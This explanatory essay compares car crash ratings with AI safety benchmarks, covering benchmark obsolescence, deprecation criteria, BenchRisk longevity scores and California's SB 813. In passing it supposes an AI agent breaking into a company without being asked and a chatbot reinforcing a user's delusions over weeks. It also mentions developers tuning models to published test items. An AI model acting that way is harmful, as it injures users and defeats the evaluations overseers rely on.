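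A car's occupant safety rating does not measure the risk it poses to pedestrians. Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian protection since 1997 and has counted it towards a single overall star rating since 2009. Pastor (2013) compared its pedestrian scores with German crash records and estimated that a pedestrian hit by a car with 22 points was about 35 percent less likely to die than one hit by a car with 5 points. American regulators decided to add pedestrian protection to their rating programme only in 2024. Annual pedestrian deaths in the United States had risen from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, partly because of speed, road design and larger vehicles.

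### Euro NCAP's expiring stars

In 2005 the Fiat Punto earned five stars from Euro NCAP for protecting adults. In 2017 Euro NCAP tested essentially the same car again and gave it no stars. By then the tests had become harder, competitors had improved, and the overall rating included equipment to prevent crashes, for which the Punto scored zero.

Euro NCAP now shows the year of each rating and lets it expire after six years. The expiry stops manufacturers from advertising old stars indefinitely on designs they still sell. Euro NCAP introduced another rating scheme in 2026 and plans to revise its tests every three years.

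A buyer choosing between a used car with five stars from 2012 and one with four stars from 2022 can tell from the dates that the ratings mean different things, but she has no common scale for comparing them. Researchers also need new evidence when a test changes. Teoh and Lund used ten years of crashes to check one side test, and the 70 percent reduction in deaths they found supports only the version they studied. By 2021 that test had become so easy that the institute raised the barrier's weight to 4,180 pounds and its speed to 37 mph, which increased the energy of the impact by about 80 percent. The first 20 small SUVs to take the new test had all been rated good in the old one, but only one was rated good in the new one.

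### Five benchmark developers

AI developers release new models far more often than carmakers redesign cars, yet many benchmark developers do not revise their tests at all. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four then working in industry and one in academia (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

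The developers knew that a benchmark could go out of date. One pointed out that an older collection of harmful content would not include the bad advice that had spread about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Another said that his work on mental health felt like "playing catch up" with online communities that kept finding ways around safeguards. But the developers had little reason to do the extra work of updating a benchmark. One had planned to maintain his but gave up because he could not tell whether anyone was using it. The mental health researcher needed new data that were hard to get.

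The interviewers tried to keep the discussion to changes in the meaning of concepts such as safety, but the developers kept returning to leaked questions, saturation and Goodhart's law, problems they encountered more often. The developer who did update his benchmark estimated an expiry date for each dataset because he expected models to learn its prompts soon after publication.

Industry participants also described safety evaluations that companies constantly revise using records of real conversations, user complaints and attacks by their own testers. These evaluations are private and do not use published benchmarks. The public may therefore see a fixed score while a company bases its decisions on newer evidence. Li and colleagues recommend that companies publish descriptions of their internal methods and that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tell benchmark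 developers how people use their tests.

The interviews covered five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts and social media, so they cannot show how common neglect is. They are better evidence about its causes, which seem likely to affect other developers. Researchers get credit for publishing a benchmark, whereas a car-rating organisation exists to keep rating cars.

### When to retire a benchmark

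San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose seven grounds for updating or retiring a benchmark:

- Saturation: models score too near the top to show further gains.
- Contamination: models have memorised the test items.
- Statistical bias: an unbalanced set of answers lets a model score well without the ability in question.
- Annotation errors: too many of the marked answers are wrong.
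- Task obsolescence: the task no longer matters or models have effectively solved it.
- Invalidated assumptions: a simplification in the test no longer fits how people use AI.
- Semantic drift: the meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

One study of the knowledge test MMLU found annotation errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it checked, against about 6.5 percent across the whole benchmark. Someone using the total score might tolerate these errors, but someone using the virology questions to judge biological risk should not.

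The first four problems can arise while the harm model is still right. A newly discovered pathway to harm fits best under invalidated assumptions, for which San Joaquin and colleagues usually recommend retiring the benchmark completely. Retiring it can be too drastic. If testers of a chatbot discover that harm also builds up over long conversations, single requests for weapons instructions are still worth testing. They can keep the old items, narrow the claim about what those items measure, and add a second test for long conversations. The seven grounds don't include failure to predict injuries, although that would be the best reason to stop using a safety score. The list is open to additions and sets no thresholds.

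The proposed procedure has three stages. First, someone regularly reviews the benchmark against the criteria. Second, if it fails, they publish a report that names any replacement and explains both the decision to withdraw it and how to interpret past results. Third, they notify users and mark the benchmark as withdrawn wherever people find it, much as journals mark retracted papers. The EU's AI Office, for example, could keep a list of withdrawn tests for dangerous capabilities and require companies to correct their documents by a deadline.

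Government agencies or industry panels could start this process themselves, because some benchmarks no longer have anyone in charge. San Joaquin and colleagues also point out that AI companies have little incentive to retire a test that makes their models look good. Benchmark developers could appeal. The instructions for past results are the most useful part for buyers, who need to know whether an old score was wrong from the start or became outdated later.

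### BenchRisk's scores for longevity

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* describes BenchRisk, a project that rates benchmarks themselves. Its researchers read the public documents of 26 benchmarks and compiled 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 measures that could reduce the risk. They gave each failure a severity from 0 to 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, which assumes the failure will happen. Risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for each reduction in risk.

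For instance, developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts its likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. A second measure that halved the remaining likelihood would lower the risk to 0.12. The researchers add up the points in each of five areas and convert the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

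One of the areas is longevity, meaning whether a benchmark stays reliable over time. AILuminate scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning on puzzles, scored 52. The other 24 benchmarks scored 28 or less, and half of the 26 scored 5 or less. Among these, AIR 2024 scored 4, while ETHICS, BBQ and TruthfulQA, which test ethics, bias and truthfulness respectively, all scored 0.

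AILuminate, the top scorer, shares at least one author with BenchRisk, but so does BBQ, which scored 0. The scores also depend on judgement. When five of the BenchRisk researchers separately reviewed BBQ, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 measures. That disagreement hardly explains a gap between 75 and 5, though it would matter for a gap of a few points.

The scores are low mainly because academic researchers publish their test items so that others can repeat and criticise the work, which also lets model developers train on them. The items in AILuminate and the private ARC-AGI test are secret, so outsiders cannot examine them as closely as Stewart and colleagues examined HarmBench, an analysis that required the individual items. Benchmark developers could keep current items private and release old ones when they replace them, so that auditors could study them later.

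Keeping prompts secret also doesn't keep a harm model up to date. Even if its prompts never leaked, a test of single malicious requests would miss an agent that breaks into a company without being asked. A high longevity score is therefore better evidence that developers cannot easily exploit a benchmark than that the benchmark covers today's harms. The researchers tried to compare longevity scores with how quickly models had beaten seven benchmarks, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion. Models had recently beaten even the original ARC-AGI challenge.

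### The intrusion-detection datasets

Computer security researchers spent years testing intrusion-detection systems on outdated datasets. These systems look for signs of an attack in network traffic, and the datasets contain recorded traffic with each connection labelled normal or attack. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that such datasets stayed in wide use for more than a decade, although they were obsolete within two years of release. They date the datasets to the early 1990s, but the analysis they cite concerns KDD Cup 99, which was released for a competition in 1999.

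In that analysis, published in 2009, Tavallaee and colleagues found that about 78 percent of the training records and 75 percent of the test records were duplicates. Floods of identical connections made up much of the data, so a detector could score well by recognising them while missing rarer, more damaging attacks. The researchers removed the duplicates and published a cleaner version, NSL-KDD, which others widely adopted.

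Removing the duplicates made the scores more informative, but the traffic still came from a network simulated in 1998 and included no attacks invented later. Researchers kept using the data partly because others had used it, which let readers compare a new detector's score with earlier ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect current benchmarks for AI security agents to become outdated too, as companies patch the software flaws in them and models train on published solutions.

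### California's SB 813

Habit can keep an old test in use, and law can do so more firmly if passing the test protects a company in court. California nearly gave AI companies this kind of protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the versions of the bill, shows that Senator Jerry McNerney turned a proposal about occupational therapists' records into an AI safety bill in 2025.

In the first AI version, the Attorney General would have approved private organisations to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had an affirmative defence, a legal ground for escaping liability even if the claimant proved their case. This defence, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", would not have covered intentional misconduct.

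A chatbot could have earned its certificate through tests of single requests and then reinforced a user's delusions over several weeks. If the certificate was valid when the injury happened, the developer could have relied on the defence even though the tests never covered that injury. The cigarette companies had used the tar guidance in much the same way. Certified developers would also have had a reason to defend the existing tests, since a better test might have removed their protection.

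A later version weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut with evidence. The next version, which Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) dates to 5 January 2026, dropped the presumption. The governor signed a much lighter bill in September.

| | First AI version, 2025 | Signed law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in court | A defence for certified developers | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
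| Approval of the verifying organisation | Expires after three years | No fixed expiry |
| Obsolete methods | The state may revoke approval | Not among the listed grounds for suspension |
| Verified AI system that falls short | The organisation must decertify it | No procedure for withdrawing a verification |

The state agency in charge must set its requirements for verification organisations by 1 January 2028. It must review them "regularly" and revise them for new technology and best practices. The June version of the bill was stricter, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). It would have required a state commission to review every standard at least once a year and to publish the date of each standard and of its latest revision. The signed law includes neither requirement.

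When the legislators dropped the defence, they removed the strongest legal reason to keep using an old test. They also dropped the rules that would have made old tests easier to retire. Losing those rules matters less under the signed law, which does not require anyone to hire a verifier and gives no fixed legal reward for passing. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary. But a company could still advertise an old verification, and a court could still give it weight.

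The agency may fill part of the gap. When it decides whether to suspend a verification organisation, it must consider the organisation's competence and any failure to follow appropriate standards. Persistent use of an obsolete test might count against the organisation on either ground. Verification organisations must also report their methods every year, so outsiders may be able to see which tests they use.

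CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records a companion law of the same date on registering AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, the law creates a state registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. These standards address auditors who might bias their findings to please a client, but they don't by themselves ensure a valid result, since an honest auditor can correctly apply an outdated test.

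### Stable tests and current tests

Revising a test every year would make it hard to see whether products were improving and would leave no time to check the scores against injuries. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that security benchmarks combine a stable set of tasks, for comparison over time, with a changing set based on recent flaws. They compare the changing set to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy.

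Testers can also link two versions of a test by running the same products on both. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 4 percent of the prompts in an old benchmark and 10 percent of those in a new version. A newer model that scores 6 percent on the new version might look worse than the old model, whose published score is 4 percent, but it gives fewer harmful replies to the same prompts. Linking is cheaper for AI than for cars because testers can rerun an old model without destroying it, if its developer still makes it available.

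Old and new scores can be linked only if both versions of the test measure roughly the same thing. If the new version adds a pathway on which models rank differently, no single conversion can turn old scores into new ones. Testers should then report the two results separately, as the crash institute does with its frontal and side tests.

A version date is the easiest safeguard to add, and there is little reason to omit it, but it helps readers only if they know what has changed since. After 2017, a parent who read a rating labeled "small overlap, driver's side only, 2015" might have guessed that the passenger's side was a problem, but most people need someone to tell them.

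Expiry works even if nobody notices or admits a problem, but the period has to be set in advance. Six years may suit a car whose structure doesn't change in that time. Three years, the term in the first AI version of SB 813, would outlast many generations of language models, and a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight with an update. For AI systems, a verification should also lapse when the developer makes a major change to the model or its tools. The early bill partly provided for this by asking certifiers to specify which updates would require a new certificate.

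Narrow claims are more likely than broad ones to stay true as testing expands. When the institute tested the passenger's side in small-overlap crashes, the results disproved the claim that a car "protects people" but not the claim that it "protects the driver." Buyers may still ignore the limits of a narrow claim, as smokers did with the tar rating.

A trigger for review ties the revision to evidence, but a poor trigger can penalize a certifier whose ratings are accurate. The first AI version of SB 813 would have let the state revoke a certifier's approval if a system it had certified caused "a significant harm". Suppose people have 100 million risky conversations a year with a certified chatbot, and one in 10 million ends in serious injury, or about ten a year. If a competitor's rate were five times as high, the certificate would have correctly identified the safer product, but the certifier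 could still have lost its approval after the first injury.

How the institute developed the small-overlap test suggests a better trigger for updating ratings. Its researchers collected cases of deaths in good-rated cars and looked for a type of crash that was common among them but missing from the existing test. They did not treat a single death as proof that the rating had failed. Benchmark developers could do the same with serious incidents involving models that score well. They would need access to incident reports, which AI companies mostly hold, and money to pay for the new test.
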